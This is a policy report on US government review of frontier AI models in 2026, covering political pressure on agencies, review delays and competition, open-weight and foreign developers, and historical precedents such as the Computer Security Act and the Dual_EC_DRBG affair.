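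Congress designed the commission to resist presidential pressure. No more than three of its five members may belong to one party, and the statute lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump nevertheless dismissed both Democratic members in March 2025. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the commission's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The case involved the same chairman and a civilian agency, though it did not concern AI.

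### Security agencies or presidential control

| Decision | Who acted | Were like cases treated differently? | Were there reasons unrelated to risk? | Did officials bypass a procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled signing and 30-day limit | President | No | Yes, mainly competition with China | Yes, after private calls |
| Supply chain designation | Pentagon | Yes | Yes, in Judge Lin's view | Yes, in Judge Lin's view |
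| Removal of Burns | Commerce and the White House | Unclear | Probably, if the *Post* is right | None known |
| Limits on Mythos | White House | Probably not | Little evidence | None existed |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Commerce | Disputed | Partly | No review was required |
| FTC investigation | FTC | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The Pentagon was responsible for the worst case, which gives some support to people who fear oversight by security agencies. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA also pushed for export controls on Anthropic, while others in the administration urged caution. But pushing for tougher action doesn't show a political motive, especially at agencies whose job is to guard against foreign spies.

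Civilian agencies made several of the other decisions. Commerce suspended Fable 5, and the testers who came under pressure were at CAISI, the kind of civilian body that Merve Hickok and others want in charge. Besides removing Burns, the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments and later asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention.

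Commerce also has its own political interests. In September Lutnick was eager to counter negative messages about AI before the midterm elections, according to people cited in The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. An alarming report from CAISI would have made that harder. His concern in September does not explain the order to stop publishing, which came in June, but it shows why a civilian minister might prefer not to publish such reports.

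These cases suggest that close presidential control matters more than whether an agency is a security agency. The defence secretary, the commerce secretary and the head of a testing centre all know that the president can remove them. Putting CAISI in charge of covered models would not protect decisions about them from politics if the White House could still replace CAISI's director within a week.

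The choice of agency could still affect whether political use of oversight is discovered. Anthropic won in San Francisco partly because Judge Lin could read the memorandum that linked the company's risk level to the press. A similar NSA memorandum about a covered model might have been classified, and the developer would have had little chance of getting a court to look for it. Export controls have a similar problem even when a civilian agency administers them, because Congress exempted them from the usual review for arbitrary decisions. National security powers are therefore attractive to an official with a political motive, whichever department holds them.

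There are only a few cases, all from a single administration, and most involve one company, Anthropic. Anthropic argued with the government more than its rivals did, but in the spring of 2026 it also had the model that most worried security officials. It is therefore hard to tell whether political conflict or security concerns explain the government's actions. There is also no federal AI agency with real independence from the president for comparison.

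### What a Democratic Congress can change

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026 and will take control in January. Trump will still choose who runs the agencies, and he can veto bills that limit his power over them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

Democrats will need no Republican votes to issue subpoenas from the committees they control. Subpoenas could help most with Fable 5, where it is still unknown whether anyone had measured the risk before Lutnick sent his letter. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler in July whether Amazon had complained to the White House first, and he declined to confirm or deny it. A committee with a Democratic majority could demand any risk assessment and the messages between officials. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, has already complained that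 the government makes policy through private letters to individual companies.

Congress also controls the budget of Kessler's bureau, which has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. In return, Congress could require the bureau to explain in writing why it restricted an AI model, within a few days of doing so. Trump would find it harder to veto this condition if it were part of a large spending bill. Republicans might support the condition too, since Representative Keith Self asked at the same hearing whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement.

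Two bills introduced in the House would make the rules more uniform, though they would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress if the present one does not pass them. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the AI Incident Reporting Act, from Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the most advanced developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to Commerce within seven days. Commerce would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. Officials would find it harder to pursue one company and ignore another, because the same rule would apply to all these developers and people outside the executive branch would know about the worst cases.

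The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with the Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies to be able to slow or shut down their models in an emergency. A working switch could prevent a disaster, but it would also make it easier for the government to pressure a company. Congress would need to specify who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and how quickly a court can review the order.

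Oversight by Democrats could become political too. Musk, Sacks and Zuckerberg are obvious targets for a party that resents their influence on Trump. A committee could investigate their companies but ignore similar incidents at others, just as an agency can treat like cases differently.

The administration can also resist by claiming privilege and waiting while the courts decide. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not interview him until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

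## Effects on competition between AI developers

David Sacks objected to government reviews mainly because a company that waits for officials may lose its lead. Oversight can also shift business between companies through the choice of early customers, the cost of secure facilities, federal purchasing, and knowledge of a secret threshold. Nobody appears to have measured these effects, so most claims about them are inferences from the order's text and a few reported cases.

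### How much time a review adds

Let W be the length of the review in days, and P the number of days of a company's other pre-release work that can run alongside it. The review then adds this delay:

added delay = max(0, W − P)

If P is 21 days, a 30-day review adds 9 days, and the 90-day review in the May draft would have added 69 days. The table gives the added delay in days for other values.

| Review window | P = 0 | P = 14 | P = 21 | P = 30 |
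|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 30 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| 90 days | 90 | 76 | 69 | 60 |

Sacks claimed that cutting the review period to 30 days lets companies take part "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). For a full-length review, this is true only if the developer would have spent at least 30 days preparing the model for release anyway. No developer seems to have published how long its preparation takes. The closest evidence is OpenAI's statement in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening the model's safeguards, which could mean two weeks or six. The website Tech Jack Solutions relayed a CNN report that companies had asked for a window as short as 14 days, but warned that the figure was unverified. If it is right,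 companies may have thought that a review longer than about two weeks would delay their releases, though they may also have been bargaining.

The framework's reported terms would reduce the work a company can do while the government reviews its model. By the time a model is close enough to public release for officials to want it, the company has finished most of its own testing. If the limits on staff access that Axios reported also apply to the company's testers, the company could do little work on the model during the review, and the release would be delayed by nearly the full 30 days.

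Time spent deciding whether a model is covered also adds to the delay. If officials took 14 days to decide and then used all 30 days for the review, the delay with P at 21 would be 23 days. But 30 days is a maximum, and a quick review might add no delay. Sacks's claim is therefore plausible for a company that plans well and deals with prompt officials, but the order does not guarantee it.

### Comparing the delay with developers' leads

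The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A 9-day delay is about 18% of that period, but a 69-day delay is longer than the period itself, so a typical leading model could have fallen behind before it went on sale.

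These figures are for individual models, and a company can keep the lead by replacing its own model. In April, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than its GPT-5.4 Pro, the previous leader in Epoch's table. A short delay to one model therefore matters less to a company that releases models often.

A delay changes the order in which developers launch their models only if it affects some developers more than others. Suppose Company A finishes a model on March 1 and Company B finishes a similar one on March 8. If both wait nine days, A still launches a week earlier. But if only A has to wait, because its model is just above the threshold and B's is just below it, A launches on March 10, two days after B. Similar models can get very different treatment under a single threshold, even if officials apply it honestly.

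Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. A nine-day delay in releasing an American model would use up about 4% of the average gap, and a 69-day delay about a third. These figures overstate the loss, because a company can usually keep using an unreleased model to develop the next one. Officials also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and the developers can't do this on a large scale until the American model is available.

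### The delays of June and July 2026

No one has publicly reported a completed 30-day review under the framework, but the government held up two American models in the summer. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, but that day it began a limited preview instead, at the request of two White House offices. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public therefore waited about 12 days longer than OpenAI had planned.

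OpenAI had been ready to launch and had little work left to do, so the whole 12-day wait counted as delay. The weakness in Sacks's claim is that a company can plan around a review it knows about in advance, but not around a request made in the week of the launch.

The export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days in June, over a third of the median lead. Fable 5 scores 161.0 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, a difference within the margins of error. Anthropic thus had to withdraw its best public model while OpenAI could keep selling one about as good. Some customers presumably switched, but there are no public sales figures to confirm it.

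Sen (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, wrote that the government had used the "voluntary" system to shape the release of two powerful models within weeks of the order. But the agencies did not finish the framework until August, and the government used a different legal power in the Anthropic case, so the two cases are better evidence of what happens without settled rules. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process at the time an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. A published timetable could help developers even if it allowed longer reviews, because they could tell customers when to expect a model.

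### Early access as a commercial advantage

Suppose two security firms search their clients' software for flaws. One receives a powerful new model in May as a trusted partner, and the other gets it at the public release in August. For three months the first firm can find flaws that its competitor misses, and some clients who switch to it may not switch back. The developer also benefits, because it can earn money from its approved partners while a rival developer is still waiting for officials to approve any of its own.

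According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the order has no criteria for choosing partners, and on the day Trump signed it, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200. An access list of that size could affect competition across the security industry, and a firm left off it would have more reason to complain than if only a handful of companies had access.

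Accounts of the GPT-5.6 launch differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which might mean only that it told officials who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the administration had to approve customers case by case. The withheld messages clearing trusted partners support that report, since the earliest is dated the day before OpenAI's preview. But that message may have concerned Anthropic's customers, some of whom regained access to Mythos 5 on the day of the preview.

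The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines officials giving a new model to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But even an impartial official would have to harm security or competition to some extent, because some of the best candidates for early access also build competing models. Google and Microsoft maintain software that billions of people use, so excluding their security teams could leave that software exposed, while including them lets two large rivals examine a competitor's product before it goes on sale.

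### Small developers

Taking part probably costs a large company and a small one similar amounts, so the burden is heavier for the small one. The reported terms include high-security storage and detailed access logs. In comments reproduced in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, Dean Ball noted that most staff at AI laboratories have no security clearance. A clearance normally requires American citizenship, which is a further obstacle for a company with many foreign researchers. The real cost is not public, but if the staff and facilities cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 10% for one with sales of $50 million.

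Axios' sources expected the framework to exempt companies with less advanced systems, which would let many small developers release models without waiting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some observers thought lighter obligations could help companies catch up with the leaders. A small company would face the heavier obligations once it built its first model good enough to compete with the leaders' models.

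A newcomer would also know less about the rules than its competitors. A company that has been through review a few times can guess how officials will treat its next model, plan the launch, and give customers a date. It might also offer a version with slightly weaker hacking capabilities to avoid review. A newcomer has to plan for the worst case or take a chance. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act, which a small developer can read for itself.

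Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, although a White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Officials had good reason to consult the three, which build the models that caused the alarm. But companies that help write rules can ask for terms they already meet, such as the security standards of their own data centres.

Federal purchasing could add to the large companies' advantage. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts law, argued that companies would need to take part in the process if they wanted federal business. No published rule requires them to, but a cautious purchasing officer might prefer a model that the NSA has examined. If private buyers did the same, companies outside the process would lose sales.

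The big developers have been less hostile to reviews than Sacks's argument suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support for the voluntary scheme when the draft still allowed 90 days for reviews, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). They may have expected most reviews to be shorter, or thought the danger justified the wait. OpenAI also called for mandatory testing by CAISI. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* argues that this probably reflects both real safety concerns and business interests, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies.

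### Open-weight models

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it, and anyone with a copy can train away the safeguards. Time to patch software before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, which the developer can still withdraw.

The order has no rules on how staged access would work for open-weight models. A developer could run the model on its own servers for the trusted partners and publish the weights a few months later. Or it could send the partners the weights, but then a leak by any one of them would amount to a full release. Some developers would dislike either method, because they would be sharing a model privately with selected companies when their purpose is to make it available to everyone.

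The framework reportedly avoids the problem by excluding open models. According to Axios' sources, it also states that nothing in it restricts these models after release. Developers of open models can avoid the review's delay and costs, but Nolan found that some saw the exclusion as a disadvantage. They did not know whether they could choose to submit a model, and they worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

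The exclusion also limits how much time a review can give defenders. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to an Epoch AI index of general ability. The gap in hacking skill may be different. If it is similar, attackers will be able to download an equally capable model that no official has reviewed about four months after a closed one appears. Companies that waited for a review will then be competing with a free alternative.

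### Foreign developers

Many of the best open models are Chinese, so an exemption meant to help developers of open models also helps Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

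But including open models would have done little to restrain Chinese developers, who have no reason to send unreleased models to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models like Moonshot's Kimi K3. The government has considered other measures, including an advisory against using Chinese models and rules that would make American companies that host the models liable for security breaches. These could protect American developers from cheaper competitors at home but would have less effect on customers in Brazil or Indonesia.

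The order refers to "AI developers" without requiring them to be American, so companies in allied countries, such as France's Mistral, could perhaps take part. They would have to show their unreleased work to a foreign intelligence agency, and their own governments might object. By staying out, Mistral could lose sales in the United States if American buyers came to expect an NSA review, but it might gain sales in Europe if buyers there distrusted that review.

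### Foreign customers

Merve Hickok and Samuel Hammond warned that an NSA review could make foreign buyers distrust American models. Even if the agency did not tamper with a model, a foreign ministry might worry that NSA testers had found, and kept for their own use, a way to make it reveal confidential information. But many of these buyers already send their data to American companies that must obey American surveillance laws, so the review might add only a little to their distrust.

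The June export controls gave foreign customers a more concrete reason to hesitate. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and that Legion, a legal technology company with offices in Canada, sued over its staff's loss of access. HSF Kramer advises businesses to plan for suddenly losing access to American models. This risk comes from Commerce's powers, so having a civilian agency run the tests would not remove it.

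RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* describes a smaller risk, because foreign customers who refused American models would fall behind. Neither prediction is supported by sales figures. The risk probably depends on the size of the American technical lead, since customers will tolerate more restrictions from a supplier when the alternatives are much worse.

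Allied governments also don't know whether they can get models early. In October, it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If only American officials have access for the first 30 days, the UK's AI Security Institute might have to wait to start its own tests.

### How early access could help developers and buyers

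Early access lets organisations find and fix software vulnerabilities before a model is released more widely, a benefit that a comparison of release dates leaves out. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities were disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the previous record, as organisations with early access to AI models found and fixed bugs. Some of the increase may have other causes. These organisations also got access mainly through the developers' own programmes, so the figure is better evidence for staged release than for NSA review. Developers benefit from this work too, because their models will do less damage if criminals misuse them after the software has been patched.

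A government review could help small developers if it covered some of their security costs. A start-up cannot afford to build a realistic practice network or hire people who know how foreign intelligence services break into computers. If the NSA tested a start-up's model for free and let the company use a secure government facility, the start-up would get testing and facilities that only its largest rivals can pay for. It is not publicly known whether the framework offers this.

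The review might also reassure buyers, especially banks and hospitals that cannot test a frontier model themselves, but they could easily misunderstand the result. A designation means that a model is unusually good at hacking, not that it is safe to use, and a model below the threshold could still leak patients' records or give bad advice.

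## What earlier security oversight of civilian technology shows

Executive Order 14409 is too new to show whether anyone could correct it if it worked badly. A president can revoke it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, but an agency that loses a formal power may keep the staff, secrets and contacts that came with it. In at least four earlier cases, US security agencies had or wanted a say over a civilian technology, and their authority was later limited or transferred.

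### The Army and atomic energy, 1945–46

When the Second World War ended, the Army ran all American work on atomic energy through the Manhattan Project. War Department lawyers drafted a bill for peacetime control, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The bill would have created a part-time commission and a powerful full-time administrator, and allowed serving military officers to hold these posts. May at first allowed a single day of hearings.

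Many of the project's scientists concluded that the Army meant to stay in charge, and they objected to the bill's severe penalties for breaking security rules. They lobbied against it in Washington and founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists, which some eighty years later criticised the NSA's role in the June order. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead. Truman signed McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on August 1, 1946, and five full-time civilian commissioners took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

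The armed forces could still challenge the commissioners' decisions through a Military Liaison Committee. The committee could take its objections to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either secretary could take them to the president.

The change did little to reduce secrecy. Under the Act, nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing nuclear material or using it for power was "restricted data" from the moment anyone thought of it, even if no official had classified it. In February 1946, while senators were working on the bill, the press had reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which strengthened the case for strict controls. The final law allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States. But Congress also created a joint committee to oversee the secret work, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".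 Lawmakers later used the same words to describe the intelligence agencies' duty to Congress.

The Atomic Energy Commission also had to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, a conflict that Congress resolved only in 1974 by splitting the agency. Civilian control settled who was in charge, but it did not prevent this conflict or let the public see much of the work.

The comparison between atomic energy and AI is weak in two respects. Private companies own the frontier AI models, whereas the government owned the laboratories, factories and uranium in 1945, and companies could not own a reactor until Congress rewrote the law in 1954. Congress also acted before the May–Johnson bill became law, so it never had to take a permanent power away from the Army.

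### The NSA and civilian computers, 1984–87

The closest precedent for the June order is a 1984 White House directive about the government's own computers, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (National Security Decision Directive 145). In it, President Reagan warned that foreign states, terrorists and criminals could break into both government and private systems. He made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for computer security, with authority to review and approve all standards in the field. That authority covered systems with classified information and systems with "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security.

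Reagan's arrangement looks similar to executive orders that give national security agencies oversight of frontier AI. He acted without Congress and gave the technical judgement to the NSA's director. Private companies could refuse to take part, since officials were only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" them. The Commerce Department's National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, could issue security standards for federal computers only if a steering group under the national security adviser approved them. The commerce secretary did not have a seat on the group.

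Reagan had good reasons to act. The General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's auditor was then called, surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable to abuse or fraud. GAO's testimony to Congress, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), calls the directive a positive step but adds that agencies might not know whose rules to follow, because existing law already made the Commerce Department responsible for computer standards.

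The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill Congress wrote in response, is the main record of the argument that followed. Twelve of the 22 voting members of the committee that would set operating policy came from defence and intelligence bodies. Representative Jack Brooks, who had written the existing law on federal computers, complained that the NSA tended "to classify everything". Representative Dan Glickman objected that a president could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive.

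Glickman had introduced a bill in June 1985, mainly to have the Bureau of Standards develop computer security training. Another House committee broadened it into a civilian alternative to Reagan's directive. The NSA opposed the bill, and its strategy was "one of delay in the hope that time will run out", according to the CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986), an internal memo that the CIA has since released. At the end of that Congress, the House considered the bill under a fast procedure, and it fell short of the required two-thirds majority.

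On October 29, 1986, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy under Reagan's directive that gave the administration's opponents a better argument. *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter, 1986) defined sensitive information as anything whose loss or disclosure could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". Its examples included economic, agricultural and human information. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of the Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on.

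The policy applied to federal agencies and their contractors, and each agency head decided what was sensitive. EPIC, a privacy group that later sued the NSA over its dealings with Google, says in its critical account, *Computer Security Act of 1987*, that the policy extended the NSA's authority to non-government computers. That goes further than the policy's text, but companies had reason to fear that the policy would spread. The president of Mead Data Central, which sold access to the news database NEXIS, testified that putting unclassified information into a computer did not make it dangerous. Bankers objected that the NSA planned to stop endorsing the Data Encryption Standard, a published code that protected their transfers, and wanted industry to use a secret code under NSA control.

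Frank Carlucci, who succeeded Poindexter, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with the House committees. The House passed the new bill in June, and the Senate passed it in December. According to The Scientist's *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*, an information industry lobbyist called it "a tremendous step forward". Reagan signed the bill on January 8, 1988, nearly 40 months after signing the directive.

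#### What the Computer Security Act changed

Congress gave the Bureau of Standards responsibility for protecting sensitive information on federal computers, and left the NSA in charge of classified, intelligence and key military systems. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines only where it judged that they suited civilian needs. The commerce secretary could make the bureau's standards binding on agencies. The president could overrule a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice.

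The Act also created an advisory board, with four members from industry, four independent experts and four federal officials, at least one of them from the NSA. It barred officials from using the Act to withhold records requested under the Freedom of Information Act or to control privately owned information.

The NSA's director, General William Odom, had argued that two agencies would duplicate each other's work. Kammer thought they would complement each other. He admitted, though, that the NSA had skills the bureau lacked and would probably never acquire, and this gap turned out to matter more than most of the Act's safeguards.

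#### How the NSA kept its influence

In March 1989 Kammer, by then acting director of NIST, signed a memorandum with the NSA on how they would work together. He said it provided "a structure for discussions" when civilian and national security interests conflicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The agencies set up a working group, with three members from each, to review technical security methods before NIST made them public. If they could not agree within 60 days, either agency could appeal to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and the dispute could then go to the president. NIST could not act until the dispute was settled. Congress had given the Military Liaison Committee a similar right of appeal by law in 1946, whereas NIST and the NSA agreed to this one themselves, a little over a year after Congress had made the NSA an adviser.

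In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) told Congress on GAO's behalf that NIST had apparently given the NSA a larger role than the consulting one set out in the Computer Security Act. He was struck by how much influence the NSA retained, since Congress had passed the Act to reduce it. NIST replied that the review under the memorandum covered only new research projects, not finished standards. Socolar pointed out that the NSA could still delay a project that NIST wanted.

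The GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) reports that in 1989 NIST wanted to write a standard to help people generate encryption keys that nobody could guess, but dropped the project because the NSA disapproved and would not help. According to a NIST memo, the NSA's chief worry was that the standard would give private companies better security. The report also says that NIST wanted a public-key standard, which would let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. NIST staff preferred RSA, a widely used commercial method. In 1991 NIST instead proposed a method developed by the NSA that could verify signatures but not keep messages private.

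The agencies never used their appeal procedure in these disputes. The NSA could prevail without an appeal because NIST lacked the money and specialists to develop and evaluate encryption methods alone. NIST could refuse the NSA's requests when it had a finished product and strong public support. In 1988 it renewed the Data Encryption Standard for general use, although the NSA had asked it to limit the standard to electronic payments.

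Civilian control did not quickly make federal computers safer either. The Act required agencies to write security plans, which a joint team from NIST and the NSA reviewed (NIST 1990). The GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) found that this process had done little to strengthen security beyond making managers more aware of the problem.

The executive branch did not replace Reagan's directive until 1990. The new directive limited the National Manager, a role the NSA's director still holds, to national security systems. NIST (1991) told agencies that the Act and the new directive, which was classified at the time, had clarified who was responsible for what.

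#### A second attempt in 1994

Four years later, security officials tried to put classified and sensitive unclassified systems back under one authority. The staff of a new Security Policy Board proposed a committee with authority over both, according to *Issue Update on Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a 1995 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Defense Department and the White House budget office would chair the committee, and the NSA would provide its secretariat.

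The computer security managers of the civilian agencies objected unanimously. They argued that the plan violated the Computer Security Act and that the NSA's expertise did not transfer easily, because the NSA focused mainly on keeping information confidential, while a civilian agency often needed above all to keep its records accurate and its systems running at a reasonable cost. The advisory board that Congress had created in the Act also urged the planners to wait. The Security Policy Board's staff then described the proposal as a starting point for discussion and said that nobody had set up the committee.

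NIST remained weaker than the NSA under the Act, but civilian officials could cite the law, and the board it created could object in public. Congress replaced the Act in 2002 but kept NIST responsible for civilian standards.

#### Where the comparison with AI fails

Reagan's directive and the Act both concerned the government's own computers, over which Congress has undisputed power. To regulate AI models, Congress would have to impose duties on private companies, and such a law is harder to pass. The Bureau of Standards had worked on computer standards for two decades before the Act, whereas CAISI is a small and unstable office. In 1987, bankers and database companies opposed the NSA's involvement in their business. The leading AI developers have mostly accepted the June order, and some may benefit from it, so Congress may hear fewer objections from industry this time.

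### The random number generator, 2006–14

In June 2006 NIST approved four methods of producing random numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. Encryption depends on such numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys.

The method uses two points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, which are printed in the standard, and a secret number s that changes at every step. There is a way to add points on such a curve, so that sQ means Q added to itself s times. At each step the generator does two things:

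- It calculates sQ and releases most of the digits of its horizontal coordinate as the random output.
- It calculates sP and uses the horizontal coordinate as the next value of s.

Normally nobody can work backwards from the output to s. But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. The output leaves out only 16 binary digits of the coordinate, so that person can try all 65,536 possibilities and recover sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which contains the next secret number. The person can confirm the right guess with a little more output and then predict everything the generator produces.

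Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in August 2007. They could not tell whether anybody knew d, and NIST left the method in the standard. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that documents Edward Snowden had leaked appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method, and it removed the method in April 2014. The NSA has never admitted to planting a back door, though its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the method once researchers found the problem.

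NIST had full legal authority over the standard and could have withdrawn it at any time in those seven years. But it depended on advice from the NSA, which also collects intelligence from encrypted communications. In 2014 an outside panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. GAO had described the same shortage in 1993.

Intruders can also exploit a secret weakness. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with the software in its firewalls, which used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the generator's point Q with a different one, which would let whoever chose it read traffic that customers thought was private.

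The affair did lasting damage to trust in both NIST and the NSA. In 2018 an international standards group declined to adopt two NSA encryption methods, Simon and Speck, after experts from several countries, including American allies, questioned the agency's motives. This is the best historical support for Merve Hickok and Samuel Hammond's warning that foreign buyers will not trust the NSA's judgement of AI models. But NIST recovered much of its standing. From 2016 it ran an open competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, in which teams from many countries published their designs and tried to break each other's. Companies around the world are adopting the resulting standards, which NIST published in 2024.

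Encryption standards are built into products, but AI benchmarks are not. If the NSA misjudged a model, or kept quiet about a flaw the model had found, that would not create a new vulnerability in anyone's computer. The AI case is worse in another way, because outsiders cannot inspect a classified benchmark. Shumow and Ferguson found the weakness in the encryption standard because NIST had published the mathematics.

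### Security reviews of telecom licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses companies that carry international calls and data. For years it asked an informal group from the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments, known as Team Telecom, whether foreign-owned applicants posed a security risk. The group had no deadlines. China Mobile applied for a licence in September 2011, and the executive branch did not recommend a refusal until July 2018. The FCC refused the licence in May 2019.

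Trump turned the group into a formal committee in April 2020 through Executive Order 13913. The attorney general chairs it, and the director of national intelligence supplies a threat assessment for each case. The committee has 120 days for a first review and 90 more for harder cases, after which it can advise the FCC to approve, refuse or attach conditions. The 120 days begin only when the chair decides that the applicant has answered the committee's questions, so an applicant can wait much longer than 210 days.

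When security agencies recommend revoking a telecom licence, the FCC makes the decision under a statute and has to give reasons. In April 2020 the agencies recommended that it revoke China Telecom's American licence. The FCC took comments, revoked the licence in a published order in October 2021, and defended the order before a federal appeals court, which upheld it in December 2022. The company lost, but it had a chance to contest the decision that a developer would struggle to get for an NSA designation.

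The security agencies still have a great deal of influence, because the FCC usually defers to them on national security and companies often give in before it decides. In June 2020 the committee opposed the Hong Kong section of an undersea cable backed by Google and Facebook, and the companies dropped that section without waiting for a ruling.

This arrangement depends on a law passed by Congress that makes it illegal to offer these services without a licence from the FCC, which gives the agencies a decision to advise on. AI models require no such licence. The committee also mostly judges who owns a company, which changes slowly and has a long record of evidence, while AI testers have to judge what a new product can do, sometimes in a few weeks. The FCC may also be less independent than it used to be, since Trump has dismissed members of a similar commission, the FTC.

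### How far such arrangements can be reversed

These arrangements all changed, so security oversight of a civilian technology is not always permanent. Formal authority was usually the easiest part to change. Congress gave NIST responsibility for civilian computers with one Act, but the mathematicians stayed at the NSA, and NIST continued to rely on them for decades. A future president could likewise transfer the decision on covered models to CAISI by executive order. But if CAISI still had its present budget and no access to the classified tests, it would probably follow the NSA's view in most cases.

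It also matters whether the correction is made by statute or by executive order. When officials tried in 1994 to undo the 1987 division, their opponents could point to a statute. If a president gave CAISI the lead by executive order, its defenders would have no statute to cite when the next president tried to reverse the decision.

Congress corrected the first two arrangements with the president's agreement. Truman abandoned the May–Johnson bill, and Reagan, after negotiations involving his staff, signed an Act that cut back his own directive. Neither case shows that Congress can take such a power from a president who wants to keep it, and Democrats may face such a president from January.

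Correction was also slow. It took about a year for atomic energy, when no permanent scheme was yet in place, and nearly 40 months for federal computers, which Congress dealt with in the 1980s. For the random number generator, it took close to seven years after researchers publicly explained the weakness. AI developers overtake each other so often that even 40 months would span many generations of models. A mistaken judgment about one model would be out of date before a similar process could correct it, though a bad procedure would still be worth fixing for later models.

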